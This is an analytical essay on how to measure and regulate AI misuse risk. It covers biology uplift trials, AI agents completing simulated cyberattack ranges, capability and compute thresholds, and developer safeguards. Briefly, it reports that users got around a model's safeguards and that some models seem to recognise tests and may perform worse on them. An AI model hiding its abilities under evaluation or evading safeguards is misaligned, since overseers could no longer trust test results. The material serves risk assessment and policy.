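Experts write most biology test questions in technical language, and a model only has to answer them, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to notice what has gone wrong, describe it, and judge whether the reply makes sense. In Hong and colleagues' trial, models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but frequently made mistakes in the DNA task, which participants often didn't recognize. Forty percent of the model group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

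An AI model can greatly improve an attacker's planning yet raise the chance of a successful attack by only a few percentage points. Suppose an attacker needs both a sound plan and successful laboratory work, and a model raises the chance of a sound plan from 20 to 80 percent but leaves the chance of laboratory success at 5 percent. If the two are independent, the overall chance of success quadruples from 1 to 4 percent, but 96 in 100 attempts still fail. A written test would detect the whole improvement in planning, while a laboratory trial with 77 people in each group would have difficulty detecting the difference between 1 and 4 percent.

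In December 2025, however, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously out of their reach. This could be true of particular procedures even if most novices still can't complete a long series of them. Hong and colleagues' trial was easier than a real attempt in that participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, but harder in that they could use the models only during sessions and had no colleagues to ask.

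### Help for trained people

Novices may be the wrong people to study. Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists but failed to produce a working anthrax weapon. A group like that would already know how to handle cells, and might benefit much more from good troubleshooting than an undergraduate would. Hong and colleagues recruited no one with this kind of experience.

Anthropic sets one threshold for models that help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and a higher one for models that could replace the rare specialists needed to develop new ones. Its April 2026 trials of Claude Mythos Preview included a task to write a virology protocol. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the system card, reports average scores ranging from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for the best model-assisted result. Protocols written with Mythos Preview still averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared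 with 6.6 for those written with the older Opus 4.6. In a separate trial about catastrophic scenarios, graders found no plan that both relied heavily on the model's help and was credible enough to carry out, according to *CB Threat Models*, from the same summary.

By June 2026, Anthropic believed that its next model, Claude Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. In September the company asked specialists in biological and chemical defence to rate the help provided by its successor, Mythos 5.1, from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. None of the specialists considered it comparable to a world-leading expert.

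Anthropic also paired five PhD biologists, two of them specialists in plant disease, with people skilled at using models. Each team had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best team without a specialist beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model. This suggests that a model can replace some specialist knowledge, but no group worked without a model, so the exercise did not measure uplift.

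Anthropic was not certain that Mythos 5.1 could help with known weapons, but decided to treat it as if it could. It concluded that the model could not replace rare specialists, citing weak original ideas, poor judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch, including doses that turned out to be guesses. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* points out that this conclusion relies mostly on the model's failings in exercises with human testers. Such findings are hard for outsiders to check, and three chemists gave such different ratings that another panel might have reached a different verdict.

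### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures hacking ability with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to stealing protected data. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the steps form nine milestones, which let AISI score partial progress.

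GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, did not finish the cyber range The Last Ones in any of its ten runs. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten runs, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A newer version of the same model finished it in six of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* That version also completed Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system, in three of ten runs. GPT-5.5 first finished The Last Ones in two of ten runs, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and it finished three of ten in a later AISI test.

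AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberate route in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs.

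| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0 of 10 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early 2026) | 0 of 10 | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | Not solved | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version (April 2026) | 3 of 10 | Not solved | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | – | – | Not solved |
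| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | – | – | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | – | – | 12 of 12 |

The comparison with GPT-4o is not quite fair, because AISI let it read and write only 10 million tokens (short pieces of text) and allowed the 2026 models up to 100 million. But the newer models were improving quickly even under equal limits. With 100 million tokens each, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps, and Mythos Preview averaged 22 in its first test.

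No human attacker takes part in these tests, so they don't measure uplift as the biology trials do. They may be more worrying for that reason. A novice in a laboratory still has to do the work by hand, but a novice with a model that can complete an attack alone may only need to choose a target and start the model. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Most criminals would have to pay more than that to hire a skilled hacker for two days.

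### How a range differs from a real target

The Last Ones was an easy target. It had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but no security team to investigate alerts and remove intruders. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards. A configuration error let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside, although they still had no passwords. AISI had to switch off one important Windows security feature because it did not work properly in the simulation.

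However, real networks often contain old equipment and forgotten accounts, which Zero Energy lacked. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. He also warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because a larger budget, better tools or a human guide might improve the results.

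The lack of live defenders matters especially because models seem to have improved less at evading detection than at breaking in. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the AI security company Irregular, gives GPT-6 Astra a 100 percent success rate on its individual network-attack challenges, up from 94 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On challenges in evading detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51 percent. An attack on a hospital or power company may depend on evading detection, but a range without defenders mostly tests the ability to break in.

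Results also depend on how a range is designed. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), a team of AI agents running Opus 4.6 took over two undefended networks, one of which had default passwords and reused credentials. The same model never finished The Last Ones. Solving a cyber range can therefore mean very different things. Zero Energy is better evidence than most because AISI did not plant a way in.

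### What developers and experts have concluded

OpenAI has two thresholds for hacking ability, High and Critical. A model at High removes important obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably well-protected targets. A model at Critical can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general instruction. OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol at High. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach Critical.

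Its evidence included tests in which Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. Irregular agreed that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but did not see it succeed against fully hardened targets. Part of the disagreement may be about what "hardened" means, since the term has no standard measure. Attacking a browser is also a different problem from attacking a whole company network.

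The International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, was more cautious about hacking, concluding that AI systems were automating more parts of cyberattacks but could not yet carry out whole attacks on their own. That conclusion was out of date within about two months, when Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones. The report's view of biology remains reasonable. It noted that several developers had added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make weapons, and that it was hard to tell how far practical obstacles still held them back.

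A finding that models can't help with an attack goes out of date faster than a finding that they can. If a model could break into a network in April, a copy of it can still do so in December unless somebody has fixed the flaws. But if every model failed in April, that is weak evidence about the models on sale in December. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, or growing a little under threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold a year, and the next two major models exceeded that trend. No similar measure exists for laboratory work, but participants in Hong and colleagues' trial used models that are now well over a year old. Open-weight models tend to reach the same abilities some months after the leading closed ones, so a finding about a closed model may also be an early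 warning about open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released.

Biology trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session, and by then developers had released several newer models. Repeating the trial with today's models and more participants would be worth the cost, particularly if the participants included people with some laboratory training.

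### The absence of a catastrophe

There appears to be no publicly known case in which a model helped somebody kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Smaller attacks are well documented. Besides the 2025 espionage campaign, AI-assisted attacks have recently hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, some of whose online services were down for days. In November 2026 the NCSC told Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*.

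The absence of mass-casualty attacks carried out with a model's help is good evidence that such attacks are not common. If the chance of one had been 80 percent a year, there would have been only a 4 percent chance of two years without one. But this absence barely helps to distinguish between the lower risks that people actually argue about. The chance of two years without an attack is 81 percent if the risk is 10 percent a year, and 98 percent if it is 1 percent a year. Someone who started out thinking these two rates equally likely should, after two years without an attack, still give the 10 percent rate a probability of about 45 percent.

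Even that calculation assumes that the risk stays constant, which it clearly has not for hacking. Someone who got useful advice from a model this year might still need several years to make a weapon. Safeguards may also partly explain the lack of recorded attacks, since a blocked request like the one about the chikungunya virus does not appear in a count of attacks, whatever its purpose was.

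## Turning a definition of harm into a threshold for regulation

SB 53 defines a catastrophe by deaths and financial damage. To prevent one, regulators need an earlier sign that a model or its developer deserves attention. Lawmakers and researchers have considered four such signs: the computing power used to train the model, the abilities it shows in tests, an estimate of the additional harm it will cause, and the size of the company.

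| Sign | When a regulator can know it | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training starts | The largest new models | Small dangerous models, and abilities that users add later |
| Measured capability | After training, if somebody tests | Models that can do a listed dangerous task | Dangers nobody tested for |
| Expected harm | After testing, with many assumptions | Effects of wide release, including many small harms | Whatever the assumptions leave out |
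| Company size | At any time | Companies that can afford heavy duties | Small companies with dangerous models |

Company size is the easiest measure to check but the weakest indicator of danger. A size threshold could cover a retailer with billions in revenue that trains a harmless model and miss a start-up with forty employees that trains a dangerous one. Bommasani and colleagues consider generic developer-based thresholds generally undesirable. Size is more useful for deciding who bears the heaviest duties. SB 53 uses it that way, treating a frontier developer as large only if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

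### Why lawmakers chose computing power

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's legislators had already used the higher threshold in SB 1047 and later kept it in SB 53. They did not adopt the lower one, so SB 53's definition of a frontier model excludes small, specialised models for biological design, regardless of their capabilities.

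*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that compute is a proxy for capability, and capability a proxy for risk. Compute is a practical basis for a threshold because models have tended to become more capable as developers used more of it in training, and a developer can estimate the amount before training starts. A compute threshold also affects few companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that only a handful can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, and predicts that the threshold will rise over time so that it continues to cover only those few.

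The EU's threshold has stayed at 10^25 floating-point operations while the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). At that rate, compute grows tenfold in about 20 months, so a threshold set at the frontier soon falls well below it. Meanwhile, better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. A fixed threshold can therefore become too low to single out the most advanced models and, at the same time, too high to catch an efficient but dangerous one.

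Different versions of SB 1047 addressed each problem, but none addressed both. The May 2024 version also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, which would have included efficient newcomers. The final version dropped that clause and instead required that training cost more than $100 million, which would have exempted large but cheap models. SB 53's definition of a frontier model includes neither provision. The EU's threshold is more flexible because crossing 10^25 operations only creates a presumption. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold and change the threshold itself.

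*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) avoids a fixed number by defining frontier AI as anything no more than a year behind the best systems on general tests. That definition never goes out of date, but it could exclude models that still enable catastrophic misuse. If the best models of 2026 can help someone attack a power grid, a model with the same ability in 2029 might no longer count as frontier, even if the grid is no safer.

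### What happens after training

The compute threshold assumes that a model's abilities are mostly fixed by the time training ends. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that reasoning models undermine this assumption. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and they often do better when given more computation at that stage. Some researchers thought at the time that gains from ever-larger initial training runs were drying up, but Caputo's argument requires only that abilities can also grow in other ways.

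SB 53 partly allows for this because it counts reinforcement learning, the later training that teaches models to reason, towards its threshold of 10^26 operations. It doesn't count inference, the computation that a finished model does for its users. None of the legal regimes that *Beyond Training* (2026) compares attaches a duty to inference.

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give examples of how much this can matter. A small Qwen model, with about 4 billion parameters, matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini by using a method that repeatedly combines many attempted answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's Gemini 3 on several prominent tests by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text, although Gemini 3 was the better model overall. Tools help too. Google's Big Sleep, which joined a language model to a code browser and a debugger, was the first such system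 to find a previously unknown security flaw. A user can also have one model plan an attack, another write the code and a third check the results. Together they may do what none could do alone, but the law measures each model's training separately.

*Beyond Training* lists four ways, taken from earlier research, that a developer could stay under the threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using unusually large amounts of compute for inference. A developer might also report a falsely low figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no jurisdiction with an independent technical means of checking the figures that companies report.

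Compute is still useful. Extra inference and better tools usually achieve more with a stronger model, so the largest models are a sensible place to look first. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that a compute threshold probably works best as an easily applied initial filter for deciding who deserves closer scrutiny. That seems right, provided a regulator can also designate models that the filter misses. Compute is a poor basis for deciding which safeguards a model needs, because two models trained with the same amount may differ greatly in how much they could help a terrorist.

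### What the companies' capability thresholds require

A capability threshold takes effect when a model can do something dangerous, regardless of how much compute went into it. The main examples are voluntary company policies: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Policy | Weapons | Cyberattacks |
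|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: gives novices meaningful help to make known biological or chemical threats. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or does the whole job without people | High: removes obstacles to large-scale operations. Critical: attacks many well-protected systems unaided |
| Google, April 2026 | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" (CBRN) | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
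| Anthropic, July 2026 | Significantly helps people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons, or replaces the scarce experts needed for new ones | No threshold in this policy; Anthropic dropped the category in February 2026 |

These thresholds are hard to compare because OpenAI's are based on what a model can do and Google's on how much harm would follow. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks without reaching Google's threshold. Anterola and colleagues point to a practical consequence of the difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies. In April 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High for cyberattacks, which led to extra safeguards and a trusted-access programme. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did better on the same simulated network but crossed no cyber threshold, because Anthropic's policy didn't have one. Anthropic may still have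 taken precautions, and it deals with SB 53's definition in separate documents.

The baselines also differ. In its threshold for novices, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, while Google compares its models with a world without generative AI. For new weapons, Anthropic includes the best AI models of 2023 in its baseline. These fixed baselines avoid the problem of measuring risk against competitors, but Google does consider rivals' models later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

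Even a single company can have trouble wording a threshold. In April 2026 Anthropic's threshold for new weapons referred to giving "significant help" to people trying to make them. According to Anterola and colleagues, the company acknowledged that many existing models already met the threshold if it was read literally, and said it would probably revise the language. By July the test was whether a model could replace specialists who might number only a few hundred worldwide. This is clearer, but a threshold does little to constrain a company that can rewrite it after its models have arguably crossed it.

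A capability threshold also has to specify what help the model gets during the test. In one set of cyber evaluations, raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. A model may therefore pass a safety test at one token budget and fail it at a larger one. Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what a person with given resources could get from the model in a given time. A regulator could then set different test budgets for a lone criminal and an intelligence agency, though a developer still couldn't foresee every tool that users will build.

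### A reason not to look

If finding a dangerous ability brings new duties, a developer has some reason not to find it, and testing less makes finding it less likely. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task one time in ten. A developer that tries the task ten times has about a 35 percent chance of seeing no success, and could then honestly report that the model failed every attempt. With 50 attempts, the chance falls to about 0.5 percent. Thorough testing costs more and is more likely to trigger the new duties, which are themselves expensive.

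Ramakrishnan identified the same problem in liability law, where an alarming internal test may help a plaintiff. The problem is especially serious under a rule like Google's, which deems a model's risk acceptable if the company's assessment finds that the model has reached none of the listed levels. Google has earlier warning levels that prompt a closer look, but it also sets those levels and runs the tests.

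One remedy is to require developers to act as if a danger is present unless they can rule it out. A developer that tests too little to rule it out would then have to take precautions. OpenAI acted this way with its unreleased model Astra. On 7 August 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. OpenAI tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements, more than three weeks before it concluded that the model had reached Critical.

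The drawback is that a developer may never be able to rule out a danger with confidence. If every new model gets the same precautionary label, the label no longer distinguishes between them, and safeguards may block useful work for no benefit. Outsiders also have to check the tests, because a company could declare a danger ruled out on weak evidence. Even good testers can be misled, since some recent models seem to recognise tests and may perform worse on them.

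If a duty to test for dangerous abilities begins at 10^26 operations of compute, a developer can't avoid it by declining to test. A law could therefore use compute to decide which developers must test, then base the required safeguards on the abilities they find or can't rule out.

### Estimating the harm directly

Capability alone doesn't determine risk. The same model is much less dangerous in the hands of fifty vetted researchers than on a public website. Anterola and colleagues try to account for this by estimating harm in dollars. They divide cybercrime into ten types, from phishing to strategic attacks on whole countries. For each type, they apply their formula for marginal risk, based on yearly attempts (N), the chance of success (p) and the harm per success (h). They add up the ten results and multiply by s, which stands for how exposed the model is:

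added harm = s × sum of (N₁p₁h₁ − N₀p₀h₀)

Exposure, s, is 1 when the public can use a model through a programming interface. Anterola and colleagues assume that releasing the model's weights doubles exposure and that vetting users reduces it by more than 90 percent.

Their baseline for cybercrime without AI is $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They take this figure from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who reviewed 27 earlier estimates and combined a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals and figures for security spending. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 totaled only $16.6 billion, but most victims worldwide never report to the FBI.

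To estimate the added harm from phishing, for example, Anterola and colleagues assume 80 million baseline attempts a year and $10,000 in harm from each success. They suppose that a model as capable as Mythos Preview adds 20 percent more attempts, or 16 million, and that 12 percent of these succeed, which adds $19.2 billion in harm. For ransomware against large companies, they assume 5,000 extra attempts, a 60 percent success rate taken from Mythos Preview's results on a simulated network, and $4 million in harm from each success, which adds $12 billion. All ten types together add $67.9 billion a year under public access.

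| Who can use the model | Exposure compared with public access | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with downloadable weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| The public | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| The public, with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | Almost 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, the developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of public access (1 divided by 67.9). This limit is inversely proportional to the cybercrime baseline, so it would be about 7 percent for a baseline of $100 billion and about 0.7 percent for $1 trillion.

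### How much weight the dollar figures can bear

Most of the inputs are the researchers' guesses, as they acknowledge. They chose the attempts, success rates and losses for the ten types so that the baseline would add up to $500 billion, and they have no measurements to support the exposure figures. The low result for vetted users therefore follows largely from the assumption that vetting works, and it isn't evidence that any actual vetting scheme does.

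Some of the guesses also conflict. Multiplying the chances of completing each stage of an attack on a large company gives an 8.4 percent success rate, but the main calculation uses 60 percent. Using the lower figure would cut the added harm from these attacks from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion. Counting only extra attempts, however, makes the total too low, because it assumes that existing criminals gain nothing from the model. If their phishing success rate rose from 10 to 12 percent, that alone would add $16 billion. Anterola and colleagues also leave out AI that helps defenders, which makes the total too high, although they show that it would still be about $18 billion if defenders cancelled out all the added harm from the simpler crimes.

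The $1 billion benchmark comes from SB 53, where it applies to a single incident, but the calculation adds up a year of separate crimes. About 73 percent of the added harm comes from high-volume crimes such as phishing, email fraud and ransomware against small firms. Even a model that never completed an attack on the simulated network would add $49.9 billion in harm by this calculation. Used this way, the $1 billion threshold would restrict nearly any model that helps scammers and would hardly distinguish it from one that can break into a company on its own.

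Only two of the ten types involve average losses above $1 billion per successful attack: attacks on critical infrastructure and strategic attacks on a whole country. Together they contribute about $10 million of the $67.9 billion, so on these numbers the case for acting on cyber misuse comes mainly from ordinary crime. The $10 million figure is based on the extra attackers succeeding only once or twice in a thousand attempts. If they succeeded 10 percent of the time, as existing attackers do in the baseline, it would be $600 million. A legislature could apply the same formula to large incidents alone, which would fit SB 53 better, but the result would then depend almost entirely on the success rates with the least evidence behind them.

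Perhaps for such reasons, the cyber threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose doesn't use the dollar total. Extra safeguards would start once a model could finish The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack, within 100 million tokens. To avoid relying on one lucky run, they would require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the method they chose, a single success always meets that requirement (one success in ten gives a lower end of about 0.25 percent), so the rule would still depend on one run. Requiring the lower end to exceed, say, 5 percent would fix this. The leading models have since solved a much harder cyber range, so thresholds for more advanced attacks now matter more.

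Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to set any threshold for biology. Police reports and insurance claims give at least a rough idea of how often cybercriminals succeed, but there have been so few sophisticated biological attacks that nobody can check estimates of attempts, success or casualties against experience. No existing test is at once hard enough for current models, accepted across companies and broad enough to cover every stage of an attack.

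Expected harm is hardest to use as a measure for biological misuse, the danger that most clearly motivates a separate category, but one proposal describes what a biological threshold might look like. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage of an attack, and a simulation would combine their estimates. Safeguards would apply if, for example, the chance of success at least doubled at the 90th percentile of the simulated results, and much of the help came at the stages that now stop most attackers. The threshold would also need an absolute figure, because a ratio alone can mislead.

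### Who should decide how much risk is tolerable

Every threshold reflects a judgement about how much risk people should accept. In established industries, that judgement comes first and engineers then work out how to meet it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that frontier AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead. Stelling and colleagues scored one company's framework at 4 percent on setting a risk tolerance, partly because it promised to bring risk to an "acceptable" level without defining that level. They wanted the company to state the maximum risk it would accept as a probability and a severity.

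Companies know their models best, but they profit from releasing them, and the public bears most of the risk. The risks from different companies also add up. If ten developers each accept an independent 1 percent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one is almost 10 percent a year. Competition also discourages restraint. Anthropic used to promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what its rivals did. It gave up that promise in 2026, arguing that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones could set the pace of development.

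Khlaaf and Myers West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that democratic institutions should decide what risk is tolerable. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found the study of nuclear risk. Starr thought that a technologist's job in a democracy ends with measuring the risk. He suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to the risks of everyday life. In a country of 340 million, that would be 34,000 deaths a year. A disaster that killed 340,000 people once a decade would have the same average, but many people would consider it much worse. Experts can calculate both figures, but they can't determine from their expertise how much worse the single disaster is.

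Khlaaf and Myers West write mainly about military AI, and they accuse AI companies and safety organisations of using talk of an arms race to take over these decisions. Anthropic agrees in principle that third parties should ideally decide which developers must make a safety case and whether it is good enough, but its policy is to decide for itself in the meantime.

Legislatures have the best claim to set the threshold, but they have set only part of it. SB 53 specifies how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic, but lets each large developer choose how likely such a harm may be. A legislature could also set the maximum probability, perhaps after consulting a panel of the public. An agency with technical staff could then turn that limit into tests and update them faster than legislators can amend a statute. Companies would have to show outsiders that their models passed.

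Stating a tolerable chance of mass death in a statute would be politically unpleasant and could suggest more precision than anyone has. Suppose the limit were a 1-in-10,000 chance per year, and experts' estimates for a new model ranged from 1 in 500 to 1 in 100,000. The statute would also need a rule on whether the developer could release the model while the experts disagreed.

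## The argument for preventing misuse at the model

When a model crosses a threshold, the company that trained it is the obvious one to act. Only a handful of developers train frontier models, while millions of people use them. The developer is usually the first to learn what a new model can do, and any safeguard it adds applies to all its customers at once. If an attacker doesn't fear prison, refusing him the model's help may also be the last chance for anyone outside his group to stop him.

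Early knowledge has already proved useful. In April 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release and gave it only to organisations that defend important software, through Project Glasswing. About 150 organisations received it, and by June they had reported more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems, according to Jacobs in *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted*. Only Anthropic could have given them that head start, but it was short. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that a public version with safeguards followed in less than three months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already completed the simulated attack The Last Ones in April.

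Soon after the public version, Claude Fable 5, was released, someone found a way around its safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that Anthropic added a classifier, a smaller AI system that flags risky requests, which blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Every user got the fix at once, whereas a fix to ordinary software can take months to reach every computer. But central control also means that one weakness exposes the whole service until the developer fixes it.

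A safeguard also covers only one company's customers. If nine developers' models refuse to help with a weapon but a tenth developer sells an equally capable model that does help, attackers can use that one. So the argument supports rules for every frontier developer better than it supports voluntary safeguards, and it weakens as dangerous abilities spread to open-weight models.

The idea that the model is the last controllable point fits hacking better than biology, where an attacker also has to obtain materials, which gives suppliers another chance to stop him. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), developers control the training data, weights and refusals, cloud companies control where models run, and firms that make DNA to order control which sequences they ship. The paper finds gaps at every point. For example, cloud companies check their customers inconsistently,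 and no binding system verifies DNA orders. The later checks in biology are therefore not reliable enough to make the developer's safeguards redundant.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

In law and economics, the cheapest cost avoider is the party that could prevent a harm at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who developed the idea around 1970, argued that the law should generally make that party bear the cost of accidents, so that it has a reason to prevent the ones worth preventing.

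*Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, a 2026 essay on British policy, makes a similar case. It argues that a government can ask a few frontier companies once to make their models resist attempts to get round their safeguards, instead of making the same request thousands of times to businesses that build on those models and have neither the expertise nor the means to meet it. The essay doesn't propose to end regulation of use, and it compares AI to cars, for which governments regulate both driving and seatbelts.

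Suppose five developers could each stop a type of attack on hospitals for $40 million a year, while 20,000 hospitals could each defend against it for $100,000 a year. The developers would spend $200 million a year in total and the hospitals $2 billion, so the developers look like the cheapest avoiders. But better defences would also protect the hospitals from criminals who use no AI or use another developer's model. If that protection were worth more than $1.8 billion a year, defending the hospitals would be the better use of money.

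The cheapest avoider can also be a company that didn't train the model. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) applies the principle to anyone who hosts a model, open-weight or closed, and calls for hosts to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. A cloud company that runs an open-weight model for its customers can see their requests, which the developer can't. The developer of a closed model is often also its host, so the distinction matters less there.

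### What developers can do

Developers can start preventing misuse before training by removing detailed material on dangerous pathogens from the training data. The model may then never learn it, which leaves less for an attacker to extract even if every later safeguard fails. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes keeping the most hazardous biological data in secure research environments. Approved scientists would run their code there instead of taking copies of the data, and only outputs that passed a risk check could leave. Withholding data suits biology better than hacking, because most of the knowledge a model needs to attack software is also needed to write and repair it.

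Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. People or other AI systems score a model's answers, and further training on those scores makes harmful answers less likely. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview from the time of GPT-4, reports that OpenAI cut rule-breaking responses by 82 percent in that model. Refusals work better against people who ask openly, such as an angry teenager who wants to hurt a classmate, than against people with a plausible cover story. Training a model to refuse more also tends to make it refuse harmless requests.

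Filters are separate systems that check a model's inputs and outputs, so a developer can improve them without retraining the model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company builds one. Staff write rules that distinguish permitted from restricted biology, produce training examples from the rules, and train a classifier on the examples. They deliberately set the boundary wide enough to catch some requests that are very likely harmless, because a filter without this margin would miss more dangerous ones.

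A filter usually judges a single exchange, while monitoring can cover an account's whole history. Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt most other safeguards, think misuse is far easier to detect this way. An analyst can consider hundreds of requests together, take time over them, and use an actual attack as evidence of what the user intended. Monitoring is the best defence against people like the spies who split their campaign into innocent-looking tasks. It also reduces users' privacy. In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, and said it would use the data only for safety. Monitoring tends to work only after several requests, so it is better suited to catching a long fraud than to stopping one decisive piece of advice.

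Trusted access gives a model's riskier abilities only to vetted users. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of which biological requests models refuse, recommends combining it with the other measures. Developers would remove one category of dangerous material from the training data and have the model refuse to discuss it with almost anyone. They would open another category to verified scientists whose institutions oversee their work, and leave ordinary biology open to everyone.

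Nearly all of this depends on protecting the weights, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the other safeguards. Removing training data is the main exception, since a stolen model would still lack what it would have learned from that data. People can get around any of these measures, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) concludes that no single safeguard is enough.

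### Preventing misuse without preventing use

Almost every safeguard also obstructs some legitimate use, which Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They propose two ratios for judging whether a measure is worth it:

value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses wrongly caught) × (effect on a caught misuse ÷ effect on a caught use)

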